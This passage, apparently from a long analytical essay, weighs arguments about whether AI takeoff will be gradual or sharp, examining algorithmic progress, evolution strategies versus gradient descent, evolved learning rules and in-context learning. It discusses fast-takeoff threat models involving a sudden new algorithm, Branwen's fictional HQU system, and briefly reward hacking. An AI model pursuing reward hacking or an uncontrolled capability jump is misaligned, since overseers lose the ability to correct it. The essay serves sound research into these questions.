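Better data has also contributed a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. They estimate that the two together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the two separate gains multiplied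 together, so these gains overlap too. Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. They also think the recipes' main value was in making much larger training runs possible, a benefit that hardly shows up in small experiments.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. Data, the largest of these factors, improves through a lot of separate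 work on collecting and filtering text, which is the kind of progress gradualists expect, though Byrnes himself draws a different lesson.

Byrnes counts this as support for a sharp takeoff. He thinks the record shows that once people have a method, they soon get close to the best efficiency it allows. If the same is true of his brain-like algorithm, there will be no long period, as Greenblatt is counting on, in which it works but needs 1,000 times too much compute. Byrnes associates this belief about rapid optimisation with Christiano, who draws the opposite conclusion about takeoff. Byrnes calls the evidence weak and says he has no experience of training language models.

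In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes puts reinforcement learning in a separate category of changes that aren't really about efficiency. A reader objected in the discussion that this leaves out too much, since reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it, which is an efficiency gain. The reader is right, and the omission matters because reinforcement learning has produced so much recent progress. Epoch AI guesses that all software improvements together reduce the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

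### EfficientZero and neglected fields

In 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to gradualism in EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Its average score relative to humans was about 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought a better measure was how much more play the older methods would need to match it. Branwen guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much.

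Christiano was less impressed by EfficientZero. The best earlier system for this task was SPR, built by a small academic group, since MuZero's developers hadn't designed it to learn from so little play. SPR learned to predict much more about the game than MuZero did, but it lacked MuZero's search through possible moves. EfficientZero combined SPR's broader prediction with MuZero's search, and Christiano thought that combining the old methods alone would have beaten the record by a good margin. He accepted that progress had been faster than the earlier trend on about 8 of 27 games. But he didn't find it remarkable for a field to improve fourfold one year, twofold the next and fourfold again, especially when few people worked on it and nobody could make money from it.

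Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depends on powerful AI coming from a crowded and profitable field, and Christiano agreed that it does. He expects far more people to be working on whatever leads to transformative AI than worked on language models in 2021. If transformative AI came from a field as neglected as two-hour Atari, he would not be surprised by jumps like EfficientZero's or larger.

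This is their real disagreement, and EfficientZero can't settle it. Its fourfold gain is below Christiano's tenfold threshold, and it happened where he would expect jumps. But EfficientZero does show that an obvious combination of known ideas can go untried when the rewards are small. Byrnes's scenario requires the same to happen with a far more important method.

### Would a new paradigm start where language models stop?

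Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AI progress will be gradual even if language models fail. He says new paradigms have taken over when old ones could no longer turn scale into results efficiently. He expects large companies to risk little on alternatives while language models keep improving. If the models stall, he predicts a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, after which progress will resume from where it stopped, at about the same rate. If he is right, the trend in language models is still the best forecast of AI progress, even for someone who expects something else to replace them.

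To estimate the delay, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something is about as long as the time since it last happened. If T years have passed, the chance of another such event within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. A formula based on one past interval is very rough, but it gives some reason not to assume that a new paradigm must be decades away.

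His assumption about the starting point has a problem, which he nearly identifies himself. Much of the transformer's advantage arrived gradually because its developers had to wait for larger budgets. He writes that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT mostly went into scaling up, and that this work is now done, so a company could give a new method enormous compute almost at once.

Suppose language models stall in 2028 and a replacement begins to work in 2031. If growth in hardware and spending keeps multiplying compute by 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the replacement starts with about 53 times as much compute as the last useful language model. That is worth 1.7 years of progress at the earlier rate, so AI would jump but still be below its old trend after the three-year stall. If the new method is also 77 times as efficient, the gain Gundlach and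 colleagues estimate for transformers at 2017 compute levels, the combined jump is worth about 3.6 years and would put AI slightly above the old trend. Neither jump is a fast takeoff by itself, but the second could be an unpleasant surprise for anyone who had been reassured by the stall.

Past experience also gives little reason to expect progress to continue at "the same rate". Transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs did, according to Gundlach and colleagues, and a successor could improve faster still. Alexander also assumes that the successor would need about as much compute as language models. Byrnes's algorithm would need far less, so its progress wouldn't have to start at the level where language models stalled. And even if large companies avoid alternatives, as Alexander argues, outsiders could develop one before language models stall.

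### Heavy investment as evidence

Greenblatt counts the heavy investment in AI as about two-to-one evidence against a small-team takeoff. Christiano has made a similar calculation from revenue. He assumed that believers in a fast takeoff expect general AI systems to earn somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before the takeoff, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. He estimated revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, two steps up, which ruled out a third of the fast-takeoff possibilities. Gradualists had expected revenue to get that far, so the evidence favoured their view by three to two. At $100 billion, four of the six steps are ruled out and the ratio is three to one, so a person who started at even odds would give a fast takeoff a 25% chance.

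Byrnes rejected the calculation because his belief in a fast takeoff concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and doesn't predict what language models will earn. He compared the calculation to faulting the law of conservation of energy for not predicting how quickly tritium decays. He added that anyone could have foreseen a $1 billion market, since translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year. Christiano replied that Byrnes does need some upper limit on the impact of language models, because if they transform the world before the new kind of AI arrives, most of what people mean by a gradual takeoff will already have happened.

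The revenue is good evidence against people who expected AI to have little economic effect until the end, and Greenblatt says Yudkowsky was one of them. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes, who can accept a very large market for language models and still expect something else to overtake them. Greenblatt's ratio seems reasonable as an average over these positions, but multiplying it by Christiano's ratio would count largely the same facts twice.

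Investment also affects the odds of a jump directly. It pays many more researchers to look for better methods, so they are less likely to overlook a breakthrough. But it also buys chips that any new method could use. If language models stalled while companies kept building data centres to serve their customers, the gap between the available compute and what the old method could use would widen every year. That would bring Christiano's condition for a hard takeoff closer to being met.

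## What evolutionary search can do that gradient descent cannot

A company with spare data centres could use them for evolutionary search at once, because the method needs little more than many runs of a model. This would matter for takeoff mainly if the search achieved something that gradient descent couldn't achieve with less compute. Searching over a network's parameters does the same job as gradient descent and usually takes far more compute. Evolutionary search can also look for new programs or learning rules, an enormous task for which gradient descent is mostly unsuitable.

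### The price of estimating a gradient

An evolution strategy starts from a model's current parameters, μ, and tests random changes to them. Each change is a direction v, a list of random numbers with one entry per parameter, multiplied by a small number σ that sets its size. If f is the score and N is the number of directions, the method estimates the gradient as

estimate = 1/(Nσ) × Σ v × f(μ + σv)

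This is the same kind of weighted average as in the earlier two-parameter example, divided by σ.

A linear objective shows how accurate this is. Let g be the true gradient, so that f(μ + σv) = f(μ) + σ(g·v). The constant f(μ) only adds noise, and practical versions remove it by subtracting the average score or by testing each direction with both a plus and a minus sign. Each sample then contributes v × (g·v). These contributions average to exactly g, but each one points along its own random v, which in a large network is almost at right angles to g. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive the size of the error. With d parameters, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of g. The estimate is therefore about √(1 + (d + 1)/N) times as long as g, while its component along g is correct on average. Dividing the component by the length gives

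cosine between estimate and gradient ≈ 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/N)

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate points exactly along the gradient, and 0 means that it points at right angles to it. For a model with a billion parameters:

| Directions per step | Cosine | Angle from the gradient | Cost compared with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | 0.0012 | 89.9° | 480 times |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 88.2° | 333,000 times |
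| 1 billion | 0.71 | 45° | 333 million times |

The first row uses the largest population in OpenAI's 2017 work on evolution strategies. The last column compares the two methods on the same training example. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so backpropagation gets the exact gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes.

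An estimate 88 degrees from the true gradient still points slightly uphill, so enough small steps would make the same progress. But if the objective curves equally in every direction, the most a step can gain is proportional to the square of that angle's cosine. A step that samples a million directions then gains about a thousandth as much as an exact gradient step, so matching one gradient step takes about a billion forward passes. A smaller population doesn't help, because with N directions and d parameters the total is always N + d + 1 passes, which is more than one per parameter. Nudging each parameter separately would take about as many passes and give a nearly exact gradient. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) describe this option in *Position* as the extreme way to reduce the noise.

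Evolutionary search needs even more compute relative to gradient descent as models get larger. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* that the number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of parameters, as does the compute needed for each forward pass. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 100 times as much compute per step, whereas gradient descent needs about ten times as much.

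### Why 30 directions can be enough

These figures assume that every parameter matters equally. Suppose instead that the score depends on only k combinations of the d parameters. Random movement in other directions then doesn't affect the score. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of comparisons a simple random search needs then grows with k rather than d. The search needs no information about which combinations matter. They offer the assumption as a simplification, since no real model fits it exactly.

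Pretrained language models seem to come close. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 800 small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 directions per step. For every unit the parameters moved along the gradient, they moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions (√(7 billion / 30)). The model still improved over 500 steps. For much of that time, all 30 variants scored worse than the model they came from, so a search that moved only to better variants would have made no progress during those steps.

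The explanation is that random changes in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length and lose about the same amount from the curvature of the objective, so the differences between their scores still show which ones align better with the gradient. Averaging N directions keeps the useful component at full size and shrinks the random component by a factor of √N. Once the random component is so small that curvature barely lowers the score, further directions add almost nothing. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to a normal step. This worked, but less well than the weighted average.

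Backpropagation also has less of an advantage in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When reinforcement learning provides only one score for a long answer, the gradient estimate is noisy no matter how precisely backpropagation computes its part of it. An evolution strategy needs only that same score.

### Objectives without gradients, and cheap communication

Evolutionary search works where no gradient exists, which is the usual argument for using it. But this advantage is narrower than it seems, because reinforcement learning can also handle some of these cases, such as pass-or-fail scores. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* presents "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, as an objective that reinforcement learning can't easily optimise. In its test with four answers, an evolution strategy raised this chance and made the answers more varied, while training on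 single answers made them more alike. But a reinforcement learning method could treat the four answers as one attempt and reward them together. Reinforcement learning could also be used in another of the paper's tests, in which a model of stock-market orders learned to increase its trading profit in a simulator.

The case for evolutionary search is stronger when a system has no useful gradients inside it, as with a network that calculates only in whole numbers or one that passes its results through an ordinary program before continuing. Recurrent networks are a partial case. Backpropagation can train them, but it has to work back through every step of a long sequence, and the gradients may vanish or explode. An evolution strategy only runs the network forwards. This would suit the persistent, memory-carrying learner that nostalgebraist suspected HQU was, and it is probably the best technical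 argument for the story's choice of method.

Evolution strategies are also easy to spread over many computers. Each machine can recreate every random direction from a shared seed, so the machines need to exchange only scores. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* encodes each score in 1.6 bits, whatever the size of the model, whereas ordinary distributed training has to send gradients for all the parameters. This could help someone train a large model on scattered machines without a data centre's fast connections, though each machine would still have to hold the model.

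The paper's main invention, EGGROLL, makes large populations practical on one chip. A random change to a 4,096 × 4,096 table of parameters normally needs about 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL needs only 8,192, because it builds the change by multiplying two lists of 4,096 numbers. The variants can then share most of their computation, and training runs at up to 91% of the speed of using the model. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that at this width the method increases the variance of the estimate by only 0.098%. EGGROLL greatly reduces the computation needed to test each direction, but the billion-parameter model in the table still needs as many directions as before.

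### Results in fine-tuning

Qiu and colleagues were the first to use an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the parameters of billion-parameter language models. They tested it with a population of 30 on seven models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the task, Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into a formula that reaches a target. The evolution strategy beat two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on every model, even though the researchers tuned those methods' settings separately for each model and kept the evolution strategy's settings fixed.

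Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolution strategy and a different implementation of GRPO. These are the Countdown accuracies for the two models that appear in both studies:

| Model | Study | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
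| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about as well in both studies, but GRPO did 2.6 times as well in the second study as in the first, so much of the evolution strategy's original lead probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. On three other mathematics tests, Abdi and colleagues found the two methods within about four percentage points of each other, with GRPO ahead in all but one case.

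Larger populations have also produced competitive results. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports that EGGROLL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests from 28.0% to 41.4%, matching a published reinforcement learning result. With a recurrent language model on a single GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown in the time GRPO took to reach 23%. The recurrent design helped because it uses little memory per answer, which let EGGROLL generate 1,024 answers at once, against 64 for GRPO. Kaya and Hashemi later found a way to test each direction once instead of twice. Given the same training time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

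A few years ago, most researchers would have thought these successes impossible. But they show only that evolutionary search can improve models that gradient descent has already trained, about as well as reinforcement learning does.

The random movement also harms abilities that the training task doesn't test. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, an older test of common sense. The evolution strategy had almost finished learning Countdown after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling as training continued, to about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, it stayed stable. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. It had changed nearly all of them, while GRPO had left about 95% almost unchanged.

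This agrees with Dailey and colleagues' calculation that nearly all the movement is noise. Movement in a direction that is harmless for Sudoku or Countdown can still affect other things the model knows. The forgetting may be fixable, since a population 100 times as large would reduce the random part of each step tenfold. Abdi and colleagues also tested forgetting with only one model, one new task and one old one. Still, their result casts doubt on the hope that evolution strategies will let a model keep learning after release, one of the abilities that critics say language models lack.

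### Results in training from scratch

Pretraining is the harder test, because no earlier training has prepared the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* trained a small recurrent network that uses only 8-bit whole numbers to predict text one character at a time. The network has about 4.9 million parameters, by the paper's formula. The researchers varied the population size from 2 to 1,048,576 and used 16 text sequences per step. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, while a transformer of the same depth and width trained with gradient descent reached 3.58.

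Evolution did better in this comparison, but the baseline was weak. It used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Developers normally train transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and usually works much better on them. Sixteen sequences is also a very small batch for gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. The evolutionary run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

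Even that ratio may make the method look more efficient than it is. Per step, the largest population needs 1,048,576 forward passes, while gradient descent needs the equivalent of about 48, a ratio of about 22,000. The measured ratio is probably much lower because 16 sequences leave most of a GPU idle and because 8-bit arithmetic is fast. A company training a large transformer keeps its chips busy, so it would have much less idle capacity to use.

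Both errors are high. On Branwen's rough scale, 3 to 4 bits per character corresponds to learning words, spelling and punctuation. The experiment does show that evolution can stably train, from scratch, a kind of network that has no ordinary gradient. It also suggests that the method could be useful when data is scarce and compute is plentiful, since larger populations learned more from the same text. That situation could become common if high-quality text runs out, though gradient descent can also use extra compute on the same data, for example by training a larger model or repeating the text.

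Chaubard and colleagues tested pretraining without backpropagation through the network's main body on a larger scale, spending about 80,000 GPU-hours in all. Their models had about 8.4 million parameters. They compared several methods at about 150 GPU-hours each, measuring error in nats per byte (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Method | Directions per step | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 64 | 2.00 |
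| One network | 256 | 2.11 |
| One network | 1,024 | 2.00 |
| One network, trained with EGGROLL | | 2.21 |
| Two smaller networks, trained separately | 64 each | 1.76 |

Splitting the model worked best because each half has its own score, so random changes to one half no longer add noise to the estimate for the other. But the gain comes from not training one large network, and training one large network is what has made gradient descent so successful. The separate networks can't develop shared knowledge. Going from eight networks to 256 tiny ones lowered the error from 1.71 to 1.68, but training took about 60 times as much compute.

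Liu and colleagues argue that methods without gradients are "underexplored, not underpowered". They recommend searching in a small, well-chosen subspace of the parameters, making more use of parallel hardware, and separating the difficulty of the task from the weakness of the method. Their case is reasonable for fine-tuning and for systems that include simulators or other programs, but they acknowledge that work on training from scratch has mostly used small networks. The experiments are still many orders of magnitude too small to support a takeoff story in which evolution trains the world's strongest model.

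### Does evolutionary search have a critical batch size?

The reviewer in Branwen's story asks about batch size, and nostalgebraist wondered whether that makes sense for an evolutionary search. In gradient training, the batch is the set of examples behind each step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, extra examples barely reduce the number of steps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, predict this point from the ratio of noise to signal:

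gain per step = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + noise scale/batch size)

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient from one example, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Evolution strategies also estimate noisy gradients, although nostalgebraist doubted that the idea carries over because evolutionary search is "not estimating noisy gradients". Kaya and Hashemi's result implies that the variance of the estimate from one direction is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, so the noise scale is d + 1 directions. Putting that into the formula gives the square of the cosine derived earlier.

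In the worst case, the critical population is about as large as the number of parameters. If curvature is uneven, the same theory gives a critical population of 1 plus the total curvature divided by the curvature along the gradient, which can be far smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter Sudoku model, Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per step levelled off at about 30 directions.

Testing on few text examples adds a second source of noise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* varied both the population size and the number of text sequences for its whole-number network. With four sequences per step, populations of 262,144 and 1,048,576 ended with nearly the same error, because the extra directions only gave a more precise estimate of what would help on those four sequences. With more text, the larger population reached a lower error. As a rough rule, each population needed about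 one sequence for every 4,096 variants, and further text made little difference.

Chaubard and colleagues found that going from 64 to 1,024 directions didn't help one network at a budget of 150 GPU-hours, because each step was better but the network took fewer of them. In longer runs with eight networks, the same increase lowered the error from 1.77 to 1.69 and used fewer GPU-hours.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds that the critical batch size for gradient descent depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on model size. An evolution strategy's critical population, by contrast, can grow with model size unless the effective dimension stays low.

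A search that simply keeps the best variant makes no gradient estimate and has no clear critical size, but its returns fall off quickly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 30 variants is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million, about 33,000 times as many, is only about 4.9 above it.

### Does it reach different minds?

A theorem in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* makes it less likely that evolution strategies, even given the large amount of compute they need, would find a different kind of intelligence that gradient descent would never reach. The theorem describes how the average update, calculated as if the population were infinite, changes as the number of parameters d grows.

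Evolutionary search adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each of a model's d parameters, so the total change has a length of about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows, this length goes to zero and the search tests only parameters very close to the current ones. The objective is almost linear there, so the average update converges to the ordinary gradient. This holds even if the objective has breaks elsewhere, as long as it is smooth near the current parameters.

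The one-parameter function f(x) = x³ shows the effect of larger random changes. Its gradient is 3x², but the average evolution-strategy update is 3x² + 3σ², where σ is the typical size of the changes. The extra term is tiny when σ is small, but in a model with many parameters, such terms can add up to a total proportional to σ²d, where d is the number of parameters. If σ is about 1/√d, they remain in the update however large the model is. If σ shrinks more slowly than that as d increases, they can grow without limit and the update may diverge.

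In the first case, an evolution strategy with a large population follows nearly the same path as plain gradient descent. If a network would suddenly gain an ability under evolution, it should also gain it under gradient descent, with much less compute. The theorem therefore rules out one way that evolution could produce abilities gradient descent cannot.

Actual training may fall outside this case. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, σ was 0.001, while 1/√d is about 0.000012. The theorem ignores constant factors, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Dailey and colleagues found directly that the objective curved strongly over the distances they tested. Ordinary curvature cancels out of the average because each direction is as likely as its opposite, but more complicated bending doesn't. EGGROLL adds a further distortion, and Kaya and Hashemi constructed a small example in which it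 pushes the parameters away from the best solution, so this difference from gradient descent is hardly an advantage.

With finite populations, the two methods also end at different parameters, as the 1,000-fold difference in how far the parameters move shows. Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend, because they reward a whole neighbourhood of parameters that scores well instead of a single point. This is plausible, and it could matter for safety. But forgetting more, tolerating more noise or giving more varied answers doesn't make a model a different kind of mind. Nobody has shown an important ability that a parameter search reached and gradient descent could not. The best place to look for one would be the networks without useful gradients. Gradient descent can't follow the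 same path there, so the theorem gives less reason to expect the two methods to agree.

### Searching over programs and learning rules

An evolutionary search can also change a program's instructions. Gradient descent can't be applied directly to a choice between adding and multiplying, because there is no slope between the two instructions, but mutation and selection still work. Such a search could in principle find a new learning algorithm, which Byrnes thinks a sharp takeoff requires.

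AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, evolved learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The search repeatedly took a small sample of the population, copied the best program in it with a random mutation, and removed the oldest program in the population. Mutations inserted, deleted or altered instructions, which came from a list of basic mathematical operations. Each program learned from one set of examples, and its score was its accuracy on new ones.

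The search rediscovered small two-layer neural networks and backpropagation to train them. On simple image-recognition tasks, its best program reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a standard two-layer network. It also found several tricks that researchers already used, such as averaging a network's parameters over training. When examples were scarce, it added noise in a way that resembled dropout, a standard method of preventing memorisation.

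An evolutionary outer loop had produced gradient descent as its inner loop. This is better evidence for open-ended search than the 2021 experiment that Byrnes criticised, in which people supplied most of the learning system. But people still chose the three-part structure, the operations and the tasks, and the main discoveries were already familiar. The candidates were also tiny. Each one has to learn something before the search can score it, so testing rules that help only in large networks would take far more computation.

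Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines gives a rough idea of how much computation an evolutionary search would need if people supplied almost nothing. She estimates the computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. About 10²¹ animals, most of them tiny worms, are alive at a time, and each performs about 10⁴ operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, that comes to about 10⁴¹ operations.

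That is about 5 × 10¹⁵ times GPT-4's training compute. If hardware and spending kept multiplying compute by 3.75 each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, reaching it would take about 27 years from GPT-4. Spending would have to grow more than 50-billion-fold in that time, which is impossible.

The estimate could be far higher than the computation engineers would need. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and most of the computation happened in animals that were never going to lead to it. Engineers could select directly for learning ability and skip simulating simple animals such as worms. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world for them to live in, and because evolution may have been lucky. If intelligence rarely evolves, one rerun would probably fail. Our own existence can't tell us whether it is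 rare, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question.

Byrnes expects the search to need much less compute because people would design the learning algorithm and leave only its settings to trial and error. He guesses this would take 10 to 100 full training runs. Using the earlier estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime, that is 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or at most about one and a half times GPT-4's training compute. Nearly all of the difference from 10⁴¹ comes from how much of the design people supply. Language models could now do some of that design work, since they can propose sensible changes to a program, while classical evolution makes random ones.

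## Whether gradient-trained models learn to learn

The strongest reason to want an evolutionary outer loop is that evolution produced brains, which learn far faster than evolution does. Natural selection takes thousands of generations to change a species, while a brain can pick up a new skill in an afternoon. But gradient descent can also create an inner loop, a learning process inside the model it trains, as researchers showed on a small scale long before large language models existed. HQU's makers would have had a good reason to use an evolutionary outer loop if only a search over whole learners could do this.

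### Learning with frozen parameters

A clear early demonstration used the two-armed bandit, a gambling problem in which two slot machines pay out with different, unknown probabilities and the player has 100 pulls. A good player tries both machines to find the better one but wastes few pulls on the worse one.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network on this problem. Before each pull, the network received its last choice, the resulting reward and the pull number. Each round lasted 100 pulls, after which the researchers cleared the network's memory and drew new payout probabilities. Over 20,000 rounds, gradient descent adjusted the network's parameters to increase the total reward. Because the better machine kept changing between rounds, the network had to use its memory to work out which one was better in order to score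 well.

The researchers then froze the parameters and tested the network on new pairs of machines. It lost less through bad choices than two standard algorithms did. One was Thompson sampling, which chooses each machine as often as it seems likely to be the better one, and the other was UCB, which favours machines it has tried less. The network did worse than the Gittins index, the best possible method for this problem. When the researchers stopped telling it about its rewards, its results fell to chance. Since the parameters no longer changed, all the learning had to be happening in the network's memory. (The published scores are averages over the best 5 of 100 training settings, which flatters the method a little.)

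The outer loop took 2 million pulls, while the inner loop learned about a new pair of machines within 100. The inner algorithm can also differ from the one that trained it. In another version of the problem, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a win on one machine was also evidence against the other. Standard bandit algorithms don't use that connection, but a network trained on such pairs can learn to.

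This is the kind of system nostalgebraist suspected HQU was, and gradient descent trained it. But such a network learns quickly only on tasks that resemble its training tasks. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that recurrent meta-learners came close to the best known algorithms on simple problems, and leaves harder problems to future research.

In 2023, DeepMind applied the same idea to tasks far more varied than slot machines. It used reinforcement learning to train its adaptive agent, a transformer with a long memory, on a huge collection of computer-generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. With its parameters frozen, the agent could explore an unfamiliar task, work out the rules and improve over a few attempts, about as quickly as human players did. However, all the tasks took place in the same simulated world and used the same kinds of objects and rules.

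### How language models learn from their context

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but that training rewards something similar to learning new tasks. A document may introduce an invented word, a character's habits or an unusual notation, and a model that picks these up from the first page predicts the second page better. Each document is therefore a little like a new task. The resulting ability, called in-context learning, lets the model use earlier text to improve its later answers without changing its parameters.

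In a simple case, a transformer can do this by carrying out gradient descent internally. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how in 2022. Suppose the context contains several inputs x, each with its answer y, and the answers follow a hidden linear rule. The task is to predict the answer for a new input q. A linear model with weights w would predict w·q. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

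w = c × Σ y × x

where c depends on the step size and the sum runs over the examples. The prediction for the new input is then

w·q = c × Σ y × (x·q)

An attention layer can compute the same sum. It computes the similarity x·q between each earlier input and the new one, then adds up the earlier answers weighted by those similarities. Suppose the hidden rule is "twice the first number plus three times the second", and the examples are (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer 3. For the new input (2, 1), the similarities are 2 and 1. With c = 1, the layer outputs 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, which is correct. One step usually gives only an approximation, but further layers can take further steps. The transformer's parameters don't change, and it never explicitly stores the weights w.

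This construction shows only that a transformer could learn this way. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers with a simplified form of attention on random problems of this kind, and found that one-layer models made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. So in this toy setting, gradient descent in the outer loop produced gradient descent in the inner loop. AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search had also produced gradient descent as its inner loop.

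The evidence from large language models is much less clear. Their attention layers use a more complicated formula, and their training text is not a list of regression problems. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning and gradient descent behaved differently in pretrained language models. For example, the order of the examples affected in-context learning, but it can't affect a gradient step computed from all the examples at once.

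Some in-context learning may involve little learning at all. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a model's examples with random ones often reduced its accuracy only slightly. The examples still showed the model what format to use, which answers were possible and what kind of input to expect. *AhaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents reuse their experience, mentions research that separates these effects. If a model can already judge whether a film review is positive, a few examples may only show it which task to do.

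Unfamiliar games are a better test, because the player has to discover the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. For each game, the model made up a compact, algebra-like shorthand and used it to keep notes on where objects were and what each control did.

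Astra's score depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% with OpenAI software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The games are short and their rules never change, so learning them is far from learning a profession. The results are still strong evidence that a gradient-trained model can work out rules it has never seen, with frozen parameters and less trial and error than most people need.

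### Does a network that imitates a search learn to search?

A training method might also create an inner planning process that nobody designed. LGS and nostalgebraist disagreed about whether MuZero's network learns to search for moves. LGS wanted to see the network beat humans at Go with the hand-written search switched off.

The AlphaGo Zero paper had already reported something close to this in 2017. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with search. An earlier AlphaGo, which used search and beat the professional player Fan Hui, was rated 3,144. The network alone was therefore nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional, but by the Elo formula, the 2,130-point gap means it would win only about one game in 200,000 against its own full version. In 2024, researchers at DeepMind reported a transformer that played online chess at grandmaster level against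 humans without search, after learning to predict how a conventional chess program would evaluate positions.

But playing strength can't settle the dispute, because a network could play well by recognising good positions, much as an experienced player sees at a glance that a king is in danger. It's more useful to look inside the network, as Erik Jenner and colleagues did in 2024 with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. They tested its network on difficult puzzles, without the usual search. A simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from inside the network with 92% accuracy. When the researchers disrupted the network's processing at the square where that future move would land, its choice of the current move got much worse, which showed that it was using the future move to choose the present one.

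In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found something closer to a search in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without examples of search to imitate. It formed plans internally, checked them and changed those that would fail. The researchers could alter its behaviour by editing these plans.

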